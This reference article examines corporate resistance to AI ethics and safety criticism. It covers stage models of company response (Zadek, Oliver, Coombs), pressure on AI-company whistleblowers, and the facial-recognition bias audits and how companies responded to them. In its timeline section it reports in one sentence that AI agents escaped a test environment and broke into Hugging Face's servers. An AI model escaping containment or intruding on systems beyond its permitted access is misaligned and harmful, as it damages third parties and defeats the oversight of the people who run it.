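# Corporate resistance to AI ethics and safety work, and how technology companies respond to critics

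## What is meant by corporate resistance to AI ethics and safety work?

A company resists AI ethics and safety work when it stops, weakens, delays or punishes criticism of its AI systems. The critics may be employees or outside academics, journalists, campaigners, investors or officials. They may object to a recruitment tool that marks women down, or to a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The company may respond by firing an employee, shelving a report, or launching the product before anyone has had time to read the report.

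Research on this kind of conduct is older than the AI industry. In a 1999 paper, the Australian social scientist Brian Martin described how powerful interest groups suppress dissent in science. A scientist does something that such a group sees as a threat, such as publishing a study or speaking in public. People acting for the group then try to stop the work or penalise the scientist, for instance through censorship, withdrawal of funds, demotion or dismissal. Martin's cases came from disputes over pesticides, water fluoridation and nuclear power.

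Resistance is broader than suppression in Martin's sense, because a company can weaken criticism without attacking anyone. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how a company can keep its review committees and published principles while its reviewers lose influence over decisions, either because release schedules leave them no time or because they can advise but not delay anything. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents and reports, which is enough evidence to describe the pattern but not to show how common it is.

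A related charge is ethics washing, which Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, describes as promoting ethics research and talk to defuse criticism and regulation, with no commitment to behave ethically. Critics can make this charge too readily. Elettra Bietti, in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), gave the name "ethics bashing" to the opposite mistake of dismissing all company ethics work without asking whether a particular council or tool does any good.

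### Disagreement, budget cuts and secrets

Companies also reject criticism for good reasons. A manager who reruns a researcher's test, gets a different result and sends back the figures is taking part in a normal technical disagreement. A manager who instead withholds the figures and complains to the researcher's boss is putting pressure on the researcher without answering the argument. Martin treats this departure from accepted ways of arguing as one sign of suppression.

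Budget cuts are harder to judge, since a company short of money may cut an ethics team along with everyone else. Martin's main test here is to compare the critic's treatment with that of colleagues who had a similar record but kept quiet. *Advice for dissident scholars*, also by Martin, gives the example of a teacher who criticises an influential local company in the media and is then the only one to lose a post to redundancy. The test never yields final proof, and it works best on dismissals, which are rare and leave records. Journals and funders turn down papers and grants every day for ordinary reasons that they seldom publish, so suppression there is very hard to show. Even proof of suppression would not show that the critic is right about the science.

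Confidentiality also has legitimate uses. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for more freedom to speak in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but agreed that companies may protect their trade secrets. One of them, the former OpenAI employee William Saunders, distinguished trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Employment contracts tend to treat the two alike. Trade secrets are details of how a system works that would let another organisation copy it. Confidential information is anything the company has not made public, including internal discussions and facts about safety measures that give it no commercial advantage. A rule that protects only trade secrets leaves plenty of room for criticism, but one that covers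 all confidential information can silence a safety complaint that would be of no use to a competitor.

### One flaw, five responses

In a hypothetical case, a company is two weeks away from launching a telephone assistant for doctors' surgeries, which listens to callers' symptoms and decides who needs to see a doctor that day. One of the company's researchers tests the assistant on a thousand recorded calls, most of them about chest pain. The assistant misses 2 percent of urgent calls from native English speakers and 9 percent of those from callers with strong foreign accents. She writes up the result and asks the head of product to postpone the launch.

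Denial means rejecting the alleged fact or the company's responsibility for it. The head of product replies that the assistant works equally well for all callers, or that a software supplier has no duty to close the gap. Deflection means shifting the blame to users, customers or the critic's methods, for example by saying that the recordings were noisy, that callers should speak more clearly, or that surgery staff ought to be checking anyway.

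Limited repair fixes the fault the critic named but leaves the criticised product or policy in place. For example, engineers add a rule that passes every mention of chest pain to a human receptionist. The assistant now does well on the researcher's test, but it still mishears the same callers when they describe a stroke, and the launch goes ahead on schedule.

Managed acceptance looks much friendlier. The company grants that the criticism is legitimate and creates statements, staff or procedures to handle it, but keeps control of the decision the critic wanted to change. It thanks the researcher, publishes a commitment to serve callers of every accent and gives her a seat on a working group that will report in six months, but it keeps the same launch date. Substantive change would alter that decision, for example by postponing the launch until the two error rates are close or selling the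 assistant for routine bookings only.

None of these labels shows who was right. If the researcher had mislabelled her recordings, the company would be right to deny the problem, and a working group may lead to a delay that no one would have agreed to in the first fortnight. How the company answers the criticism is also separate from how it treats the critic. It could postpone the launch and still demote her for asking. The demotion would be retaliation, meaning punishment for raising a concern.

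Real disputes contain most of the same moves. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 public disputes in which people made demands of the companies and public bodies responsible for an AI system. A vice-president of NEDA, an American eating-disorder organisation, accused a user of inventing complaints about its wellness chatbot, then acknowledged the problem after evidence confirmed it. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, tried to deflect a discrimination claim by arguing that its customers made the hiring decisions, but the court rejected this argument. Officials in Arkansas adjusted home-care hours for individual claimants while resisting a wider review of the algorithm that set those hours.

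None of the tactics that Pi and colleagues list closely matches managed acceptance, perhaps because they worked from public sources and could not see measures taken inside an organisation. One tactic on their list, defending a system as better than the alternative whatever its faults, also fits poorly into the five kinds. Two more, restricting the ways people can bring a challenge and withholding the information they need for it, make criticism harder to raise and leave it unanswered. A company can combine either of these with any of the five kinds.

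### Who the critics are

An internal critic is an employee or contractor who objects to a company's AI system or conduct, whether inside the company or in public. An external critic is someone outside the company who does so, such as a researcher, journalist, campaigner, investor or official. Former employees share features of both groups, since the company can no longer dismiss them but may still hold them to contracts. The two groups often need each other because internal critics know what the company is doing and external critics can publish it. For example, Google staff leaked to reporters details of Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video.

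Internal critics are not always junior or hostile to their employers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

The critics' work falls into two fields. AI ethics work concerns present harms of AI systems, such as bias, privacy violations and misuse. AI safety work aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, failure or loss of human control. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took firmer shape from the mid-2010s, when organisations began using AI systems in practice. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that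 safety researchers treat the alignment of AI with human values as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. For example, a safety researcher might ask whether operators can stop a model from deceiving them, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose values the model follows and who is harmed by its mistakes.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to help classify a different set of 3,555 papers. They found that 95.4 percent showed what they call disengagement, meaning the paper did not discuss the other field's positions in any depth. They also found concerns that both fields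 share, including misuse, opaque models and weak governance.

This difference affects which responses a company can sustain. An ethics critic can often point to someone a system has already harmed, while a safety critic more often argues from tests and forecasts about an event that has not happened yet. A company can deny a forecast for a long time. Pi and colleagues found that when harm lay in the future, the parties in their cases disputed who would be responsible for it and felt less urgency.

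Companies pay people to find fault with their products partly out of prudence. A fault that staff find before release usually costs less than one that customers or regulators find afterwards, and Frimpong lists fines, delays and damage control among the costs of weak oversight. Reputation is another reason. In 2019 AP's *Real or artificial?* quoted the researcher Ben Wagner, who regarded many such initiatives as a way to avoid regulation, and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought them "a positive step rather than a fig leaf". Etzioni added that the chief executive decides which ethical advice to follow. Paying for criticism creates tension because the employer also bears the cost of acting on it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study based on 25 interviews with ethics workers and on observation of industry workshops, found that colleagues mostly welcomed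 the workers' aims, but that the workers still met friction from several sources when they tried to put those aims into practice.

### What a company holds over its critics

The most obvious way for a company to put pressure on an internal critic is to dismiss them, demote them, or move them to work where they will find nothing embarrassing to the company. Equity adds to the pressure. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or options that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages, and anyone who leaves early gives up whatever has not vested. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before such options were due to vest, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026).

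OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing even their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. In May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "embarrassed" by the equity provision and that the company would change it, TechRepublic reported. Confidentiality agreements go further, since they can cover true and uncontroversial facts. *A Right to Warn* objects that such agreements left its signatories free to raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them.

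Publication review is a company's internal approval of research papers before their authors submit or release them. It has everyday purposes such as catching errors and protecting patents, but it also allows a manager to hold back an unwelcome finding. By Martin's reasoning, outsiders will struggle to detect such misuse, because reviewers routinely ask for changes to good papers.

For AI researchers, computing resources and access to models are the equivalent of the research facilities that Martin's scientists could lose. A critic of a pesticide can buy it and test it, but a researcher who wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's permission and usually its servers. The company can also end a project without forbidding it, by reducing the researcher's allowance of processors. External critics also depend on the company for access and for much of their information. Nolan (2026)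 concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

These forms of pressure can deter people from speaking out even when no one applies them. Martin cites a 1995 survey of 70 senior environmental scientists in Australia, more than half of whom believed that speaking out could jeopardise a scientist's career prospects or research funding. Similarly, all four signatories of *A Right to Warn* who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

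### From 2018 to autumn 2026

The current disputes date from the "techlash", the public reaction against technology companies around 2018. That year reporters revealed that the voter-profiling firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles, and Google employees protested against Project Maven. Green records that Microsoft, Google and IBM published ethical principles for AI. In spring 2019 Google appointed an outside ethics board and dissolved it just over a week later. The 2020 protests against racism and police brutality increased pressure on companies that sold facial recognition to the police, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. At the end of that year the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left Google in a dispute over a paper, and in 2021 Google workers began a boycott over Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli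 government.

Safety became the central issue after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. An open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models. A dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements followed in May 2024, and the *Right to Warn* letter in June. In July 2026, the month of the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning on social media that reached 100 million people, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, and they accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

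## What stages of company response have been proposed?

The company with the telephone assistant could give any of the five responses on the first day, but some business writers believe that companies respond in a regular order, starting with denial and changing more as they learn. *The Path to Corporate Responsibility* (Zadek, 2004) set out an influential version of this idea, with five stages and examples from clothing, food and oil companies. Simon Zadek was then chief executive of AccountAbility, a London institute that promotes accountability for sustainable development.

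### Zadek's five stages

In the defensive stage, criticism often takes the company by surprise. Its lawyers and communications staff respond by rejecting the allegation or denying that the company's practices caused the harm. Zadek sums up their attitude as "It's not our job to fix that." Royal Dutch/Shell, for example, denied responsibility for years for the carbon emissions from producing and distributing its energy products. By 2004 it had accepted some accountability, but not for emissions from products it had already sold.

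A company in the compliance stage adopts a policy and makes sure its critics can see that it complies. It treats this as a cost of doing business that protects its reputation and lowers the risk of lawsuits. Critics of Nestlé's infant formula warned that mothers in developing countries would mix the powder with contaminated water. For many years Nestlé responded by changing its marketing to make the hazard clear, instead of teaching mothers about infant nutrition more generally. Zadek does not assign this stage to a particular department, though Nike created a new one for it.

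In the managerial stage, the company realises that neither a rulebook nor a publicity campaign will solve the problem. It gives responsibility to the managers who run the core business, such as those who buy materials or forecast sales. The strategic stage begins when the company sees a competitive advantage in solving the problem, as when a carmaker bases its long-term strategy on cleaner vehicles. In the civil stage, the company tries to get the rest of its industry to act too. Zadek names no department for the last two stages, but senior executives would have to make most of the decisions.

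The maker of the telephone assistant might reach the compliance stage by publishing an accent policy and testing the assistant against it once a year. In the managerial stage, it could tie the head of product's bonus to the gap in error rates between accents. In the strategic stage, it might advertise the assistant's accuracy with every accent, and in the civil stage, it might campaign for a test that all suppliers must pass.

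### What happened at Nike

Zadek's main case is Nike, which designed shoes and clothes but, like almost all its competitors, bought nearly all of them from outside factories. In 1992 *Harper's Magazine* published an article about appalling conditions at some of Nike's suppliers. Zadek writes that activists concentrated on Nike because its brand was famous, not because it behaved worse than other companies. Nike first responded by asking why the activists were not shouting at its competitors. One of its senior managers later called that "a stupid thing to do", since it only made the criticism louder.

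Nike then adopted a labour code and, after further pressure, agreed to outside audits of whether suppliers followed it. The prominent firms and individuals it hired had little auditing experience and little credibility with labour groups. One of them, Andrew Young, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, reported that all was well. Critics challenged such statements, which turned out to be wrong or too simple, and many activists concluded that Nike was insincere.

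In 1996 Nike created its first department for checking suppliers' labour standards, and in 1998 it added a corporate responsibility department. By about 2000 it had more than 80 people working on labour compliance and was also paying outside professionals to audit its roughly 900 suppliers. Reporters and activists kept finding breaches of the code.

After a damaging documentary on British television, Nike's chief executive asked a team of senior managers and outsiders, led by Maria Eitel, the vice-president for corporate responsibility, to find out what had gone wrong. The team examined what Nike itself did before an order reached the factory, whereas many earlier studies had looked at factory managers and workers. After six months it concluded that Nike was in effect paying its buyers to get around its code of conduct. Their bonuses depended on price, quality and delivery times, so a buyer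 who turned down a cheap, fast factory because of its working conditions could lose money. Nike also kept little stock, so when its sales forecasts were wrong, buyers placed urgent orders, which suppliers met with the overtime that the code was supposed to prevent. Buyers lost nothing if a scandal followed, and head office paid the legal costs.

The team proposed grading every factory on its labour conditions and rewarding or charging buyers accordingly. The system was fairly easy to design, but many people at Nike saw any limit on buyers as an attack on the entrepreneurial culture that had made the company rich. Zadek regards their resistance as rational, because the change brought real costs and little short-term profit. He does not report how far Nike carried out the proposal.

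*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* uses the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal structures and its actual practice. Nike was an example, because it had built a large compliance department while another department's bonuses worked against it. The release schedules Frimpong describes at AI companies work against ethics reviewers in a similar way.

Zadek reports less about Nike's later stages. His account of the strategic stage relies partly on his prediction that the end of international clothing quotas in January 2005 would favour longer relationships with fewer suppliers. For the civil stage, he points to Nike's part in the Fair Labor Association from 1998 and to a speech by Nike's chief executive, Phil Knight, at the launch of the United Nations Global Compact in July 2000. Knight called for mandatory global standards for social auditing. Such standards would have made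 competitors share the cost, and he also believed that published records would show Nike to be a leader.

### How mature the issue is

Zadek's second dimension is how far society accepts that a problem exists and that companies should deal with it. A generation before he wrote, for example, most people did not think tobacco was a serious danger to health. He took his scale for this from a tool that the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk used to track debates about issues such as animal testing.

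The scale has four levels. An issue is latent when activists know about it, but the evidence is weak and most companies ignore it. It is emerging once politicians and journalists take notice, research accumulates and a few leading companies experiment with solutions. It is consolidating when there are voluntary standards, lawsuits and growing demands for legislation. It becomes institutionalised when laws or normal business practice settle what companies must do.

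A company can combine the two dimensions to judge how risky its present response is. A flat denial carries little risk when an issue is latent, but becomes dangerous when courts and customers have made up their minds. A company can also act early, as Levi Strauss did in 1991 when it published labour standards for its business partners, while every other company in its industry argued that it was not responsible for conditions in other people's factories. Zadek credits such early movers with helping to get their competitors to follow, so one company's stage can change how mature the issue is for the others.

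The scale measures agreement, and a danger can be real long before people agree about it. Many AI safety forecasts therefore start out as latent issues.

### Other stage models

Several later models resemble Zadek's. The Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, in *Stages of Corporate Citizenship* (2014), describes a five-step "stage-by-stage process". Cranfield University's *Stages of Corporate Maturity* presents a 2014 model whose first three types of company are the Denier, the Complier and the Risk Mitigator. Maon, Lindgreen and Swaen (2010), in *Organizational stages and cultural phases*, reviewed existing models and combined them into seven stages, grouped into phases of reluctance, grasp and embedment. They found that researchers disagreed about what the stages are, what moves a company forward and which theory explains this.

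*Stages of Corporate Citizenship* draws on developmental psychology, comparing companies to the children studied by Jean Piaget, whose thinking becomes more complex as they grow. If companies develop in a similar way, the stages may follow a fixed order because each requires abilities learned in the one before. Nike's history partly fits, since the company examined its buyers' bonuses only after years of audits had failed to stop the abuses. But a company, unlike a child, can skip the earlier stages. It can recruit a competitor's compliance director, or read about Nike, and examine its buyers' bonuses in the first week.

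### Oliver and Coombs

The management scholar Christine Oliver proposed a typology in 1991 that has no such direction of travel. Much earlier theory treated organisations as conforming to outside expectations. Oliver argued instead that their behaviour "may vary from passive conformity to active resistance", as *Feeling the Squeeze* quotes her, depending on the pressure and its context. She listed five strategies in order of increasing resistance:

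- **Acquiesce:** the organisation does what others expect, whether from habit, by imitation or by deliberately obeying a rule.
- **Compromise:** it balances competing demands, meets part of a demand or bargains over it.
- **Avoid:** it hides the fact that it is not conforming, shields its work from inspection or leaves the field where the demand applies.
- **Defy:** it ignores the demand, contests it or attacks the people making it.
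- **Manipulate:** it tries to change the demand itself, for example by bringing critics onto its side or influencing those who set the standards.

An organisation can start anywhere on this list and move in either direction. Oliver expected it to resist more when conforming would bring little legitimacy or economic benefit, when it did not depend on the people making the demand, and when the law did not force it to comply.

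Avoidance is the hardest of the five to recognise from outside. *Institutionalization of evidence-informed practices in healthcare settings* applies Oliver's idea to health organisations, which may set up committees, task forces and job descriptions so they can claim to have met a requirement while treatment stays the same. An organisation sincerely trying to change might set up the same committees, so an observer could tell the two apart only by checking whether treatment changed.

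Oliver's and Zadek's categories can also lead to opposite readings of the same act. Zadek places the drinks company Diageo in the civil stage because it joined competitors in promoting responsible drinking. He adds that these companies expected restrictive laws if the industry did not improve. In Oliver's terms, a campaign meant to prevent a law could count as manipulation. Knight's call for mandatory auditing is easier to defend because the rule he sought would also bind Nike.

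Timothy Coombs, an American scholar of crisis communication, arranged what organisations say in a crisis by how much responsibility the public thinks they are accepting. Replies that deny any connection with the crisis, attack the accuser or blame someone else rank lowest. Replies that diminish the crisis, through an excuse or a claim that the damage was small, rank higher. Replies that rebuild the organisation's reputation with compensation or an apology rank highest. An organisation can add praise for its supporters or reminders of its past good works to any of these.

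Coombs's theory is mainly advice on which reply to choose, and it draws on experiments about how people react. An organisation should first tell people how to protect themselves. The best reply then depends on how much the public blames it. An organisation facing a false rumour can deny it, one that has had a technical accident can offer an excuse, and one that has knowingly done wrong should compensate people or apologise. An organisation with a bad reputation or a similar crisis in its past should accept more responsibility than the event alone would require. Coombs also warns against apologising too much, which costs more, protects the reputation no better and may convince people that the crisis is worse than they had thought.

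A company that followed this advice could appear to pass through Zadek's stages without learning anything. For example, it would make an excuse when its telephone assistant first failed callers with strong accents. After a second failure the public would blame it more, so it would apologise, even if it had not changed the assistant.

Coombs's scale therefore gives little information about conduct. An earlier list of ways to repair a reputation, by the communication scholar Benoit (1997), has a separate category for corrective action. Other lists include replies that barely engage with the criticism. O'Dwyer's *An Integrated Strategy Toolkit for Organizational Crisis Communication Strategies (CCS)* classes silence, "no comment" and legal action as forms of denial. Many disputes over AI are closer to what the Institute for Public Relations calls a paracrisis than to a crisis in the usual sense.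 In a paracrisis, managers have to deal with the risk of a crisis in full view of the people concerned.

### Do companies really pass through stages?

Zadek writes that companies "almost invariably" go through the five stages, but that they may "take a few steps backward" when they face a new demand. Both can be true, but together they make the model hard to disprove, because a defender can usually find a new demand to explain a retreat.

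His evidence comes from a decade of working with companies, including Nike. AccountAbility also belonged to the alliance on clothing quotas that he gives as an example of Nike's civil stage. Working with companies gave him access to managers who spoke frankly about their mistakes. But a company that hires an adviser on accountability has probably already stopped denying that it has a problem, so his sample is likely to leave out companies that deny everything for thirty years without suffering any consequences.

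Even Nike did not follow the sequence neatly. It took part in the Fair Labor Association, a civil-stage activity, in 1998, but its review of buyers' bonuses, which belongs to the earlier managerial stage, came around the turn of the millennium or later. Zadek could answer that a few early activities do not put a company in a stage, but he would then need a rule for deciding when a company has reached one.

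The same difficulty affects the University of Minnesota's textbook chapter *Stages of Corporate Responsibility*, which applies the model to McDonald's and obesity. The chapter illustrates the defensive stage with a restaurant owner quoted in a January 2005 news article as saying that customers must set their own limits. But McDonald's had already announced the end of its "super-size" portions in March 2004, a decision the chapter counts as the next stage, compliance. In 2005, a promotion in the Chicago area gave a free 42-ounce soda to anyone who bought a Big Mac and fries. The order of these events suggests that different parts of McDonald's were responding in different ways at the same time.

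A company can also be at different stages on different issues. Zadek accounts for this with a tool that places companies on one issue at a time. Baumann-Pauly and colleagues (2013) go further by assessing separate dimensions of how a company organises its responsibilities. An AI developer might campaign for common safety tests while denying that its recruitment software discriminates, so calling the whole company "civil" or "defensive" makes little sense.

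It is also unclear what pushes companies from one stage to the next. Nike stayed highly profitable through years of protests, and Zadek found a "startling disinterest" among its institutional investors. Even a lawsuit accusing Nike of misrepresenting its suppliers' labour standards hardly bothered them. He attributes Nike's progress to activist pressure on its profitable youth markets in North America and Europe. A company that sells software to other businesses, and has no brand that is famous among teenagers, might stay in the defensive stage for as long as the law allows.

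Comparing companies is a better test of proposed stages than following the history of one. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews to study 17 multinational corporations. They found that companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons, so outside pressure alone cannot explain how a company responds. The companies might still have been at different points in the same sequence. Wen and Holweg found four kinds of response among companies criticised over facial recognition, and these too might be different points in one sequence.

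A fair test would follow many companies on a single issue, chosen before anyone knew how they would respond, and would date each action before assigning it to a stage. The following observations would count against a fixed sequence:

- Companies often go straight from denial to changing the criticised decision, without a period of compliance.
- They return to denial on the same issue when no one has made a new demand.
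- They begin the later stages before the earlier ones about as often as the other way round.

One such case would barely weaken the claim, because "almost invariably" allows exceptions. If most companies stopped at compliance, the order of the stages might still be right, but the claim that companies go through all five would be wrong. If all the companies changed in the month a new law took effect, the law would explain the change better than learning would.

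### A working scale

This reference uses its own five working categories: denial, deflection, limited repair, managed acceptance and substantive change. Their order does not predict how a company's response will develop. The table shows their nearest equivalents in the models above. The match is loose because Zadek classifies how a company has learned to handle an issue, Oliver classifies how far it resists a demand, and Coombs classifies how much responsibility it accepts in what it says. Coombs's scale has no equivalent for substantive change, since a company can apologise fully and keep selling the product, or change the product without admitting anything.

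| Working label | Zadek's stages | Oliver's strategies | Coombs's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Defensive | Defy, by ignoring or contesting the demand | Deny the crisis or any connection with it |
| Deflection | Defensive | Defy, by attacking the critic | Blame someone else, attack the accuser or make an excuse |
| Limited repair | Compliance | Compromise | Compensate the people harmed |
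| Managed acceptance | Compliance, or civil if the company promotes standards but keeps its own decision | Avoid, by hiding that practice is unchanged; manipulate, by bringing critics onto its side | Apologise |
| Substantive change | Managerial or strategic, if the criticised decision changes | Acquiesce | None |

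## How did four companies answer the same criticism of facial recognition?

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing an image of a face with a database of known faces. Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Google were all criticized over it in the late 2010s. Wen and Holweg (2023), in *A phenomenological perspective on AI ethical failures*, found that each company responded differently. Amazon blamed its customers and its critics' methods, IBM tried to improve the software, Microsoft turned to governments and auditors, and Google held back before its competitors did. Yet by the end of June 2020, all four had said they would not sell facial recognition to the police, at least for the time being.

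### Wen and Holweg's method

Yuni Wen and Matthias Holweg, of Oxford's Saïd Business School, searched two news databases for "facial recognition" and each company's name, covering 2010 to 2020. They kept well-known outlets' reports on public reactions or company responses. They also gathered the companies' own statements, using an internet archive to find deleted ones. This gave them 166 media reports and 48 company documents. They left out Apple and Facebook, which used facial recognition only in their own products.

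Wen and Holweg first noted individual actions, such as Amazon's claim that researchers had misused its software. They then grouped similar actions into themes, in this case "deflect blame to researchers", and finally gave each company one overall label:

- **Deflection (Amazon):** the company defends the technology and attributes any harm to people who misuse it.
- **Improvement (IBM):** it accepts the criticism and works on the technical fault.
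- **Validation (Microsoft):** it admits that the technology carries wider risks and asks governments or independent auditors to judge which uses are acceptable.
- **Pre-emption (Google):** it restricts its own product before competitors or the law make it do so.

They ranked the labels from defensive to accommodating, much as Coombs did with replies to a crisis. But using one label per company hides a lot of change. IBM, labeled "improvement", later left the market, and Amazon, labeled "deflection", later banned police use.

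### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known evidence of bias came from Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. In her testimony to Congress, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) recalled that facial analysis software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, on gender classification, the task of deciding whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. This task is different from identifying someone, but its errors are easy to count.

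Existing test sets contained mostly light-skinned faces. The share was 79.6 percent in one that the US government had released and 86.2 percent in another, so a system could score well overall while failing many dark-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". They ran the tests in April and May 2017, with the following error rates, in percent:

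| System | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the faces but accounted for at least 61 percent of each system's errors. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, two of the systems were wrong more than 46 percent of the time for women with the darkest of the six skin types, which is close to the 50 percent error rate of random guessing.

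Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that image quality could not fully account for the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were of good quality and showed a wide range of skin types. There, Microsoft's system made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women. The researchers did not claim that skin colour was the only cause, because the systems might also have been trained on too few examples of certain facial shapes or ways of presenting gender.

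### Did naming the companies make them improve?

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies their paper on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed, and named the companies publicly in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same portraits, which the companies had not received. It also added Amazon, whose sales to the police had become controversial, and Kairos, a small firm whose chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit.

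The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the groups that each system classified worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates fell too, so the companies had not made their systems fairer by making them less accurate for everyone else. Every product still had its highest error rate on darker-skinned women.

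Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, which might have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. Also, no one chose at random which companies to name, so the named companies may have differed from the others in ways that made improvement likely anyway.

IBM's case shows how hard it is to tell whether the audit caused the improvements. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, told MIT News in February 2018 that IBM had been working on a new model for eight or nine months. "The model isn't specifically a response to her paper," he said. If his timeline is right, the work began around the middle of 2017, months before IBM received the audit results. The audit could still have made IBM finish sooner or test more carefully. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is better evidence of its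 influence than the fall in error rates alone. A stronger study would have tested all five companies at both dates and chosen at random which ones to name.

A follow-up audit in 2020, which used photographs of celebrities, found that companies had improved mainly on gender classification, the task for which auditors had already criticised them. Doing well on that task is weak evidence that a system can identify people reliably. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on tasks that included checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces.

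### IBM repairs the bias and starts a privacy dispute

IBM accepted the criticism quickly. Puri said that Buolamwini was raising "some very important points", and the company asked the MIT researchers how to fix the problem. In September 2018 it released software for detecting bias in algorithms.

IBM also reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the *Gender Shades* test, a tenth of the original figure. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 percent, while Raji and Buolamwini counted the system's answer for every face it detected. Both figures can be accurate, but a customer who needs an answer for every photograph should expect an error rate closer to 16.97 percent.

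To reduce the bias further, IBM wanted images of more varied faces. In January 2019 it released Diversity in Faces, a set of one million photographs meant to help researchers study fairness. IBM had taken the photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, where users had posted them under licences that permit reuse. NBC then reported that IBM had collected them without the users' consent, for a technology that someone might eventually use to watch them. IBM replied that it had taken great care to follow privacy principles, that only verified researchers could obtain the set, and that Flickr users could opt out. However, users who had never heard of the set were unlikely to do so.

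The fix led directly to the new complaint, because a company can correct an imbalance in its data by collecting more faces from the groups it had neglected, but it needs those people's permission. Google faced similar criticism in 2019 over allegations that it had collected face scans from people with darker skin, many of them homeless or students, in return for gift cards. It said it wanted more varied data for the face-unlock feature of its Pixel 4 phone, and it suspended the research.

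In September 2019 IBM quietly removed its face detection tool from public sale and began to withdraw facial recognition from existing customers. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, it announced that it had stopped researching, developing and selling the technology. Wen and Holweg label IBM's response "improvement", but the company moved from limited repair to substantive change, and its withdrawal began before the protests.

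### Microsoft asks for rules

Microsoft was slower to respond in public. According to Wen and Holweg, it said nothing for five months after *Gender Shades* appeared, then announced that it had greatly reduced its system's errors by training it on more varied faces.

The other main objection was that governments might use the technology for surveillance. Better accuracy could not settle this, because a system that reliably recognises dark-skinned women can also reliably track them. Buolamwini told Congress in May 2019 that people can abuse face-based tools however accurate they are, and asked it to halt police adoption until proper rules were in place.

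Microsoft acknowledged this second objection earlier than IBM or Amazon. In July 2018 its president, Brad Smith, wrote that facial recognition raised questions about human freedom that went beyond bias. He called for government regulation and said that Microsoft had already turned down some customers because of risks to human rights. In December the company published principles for its own use of the technology, including fairness, transparency, consent and lawful surveillance.

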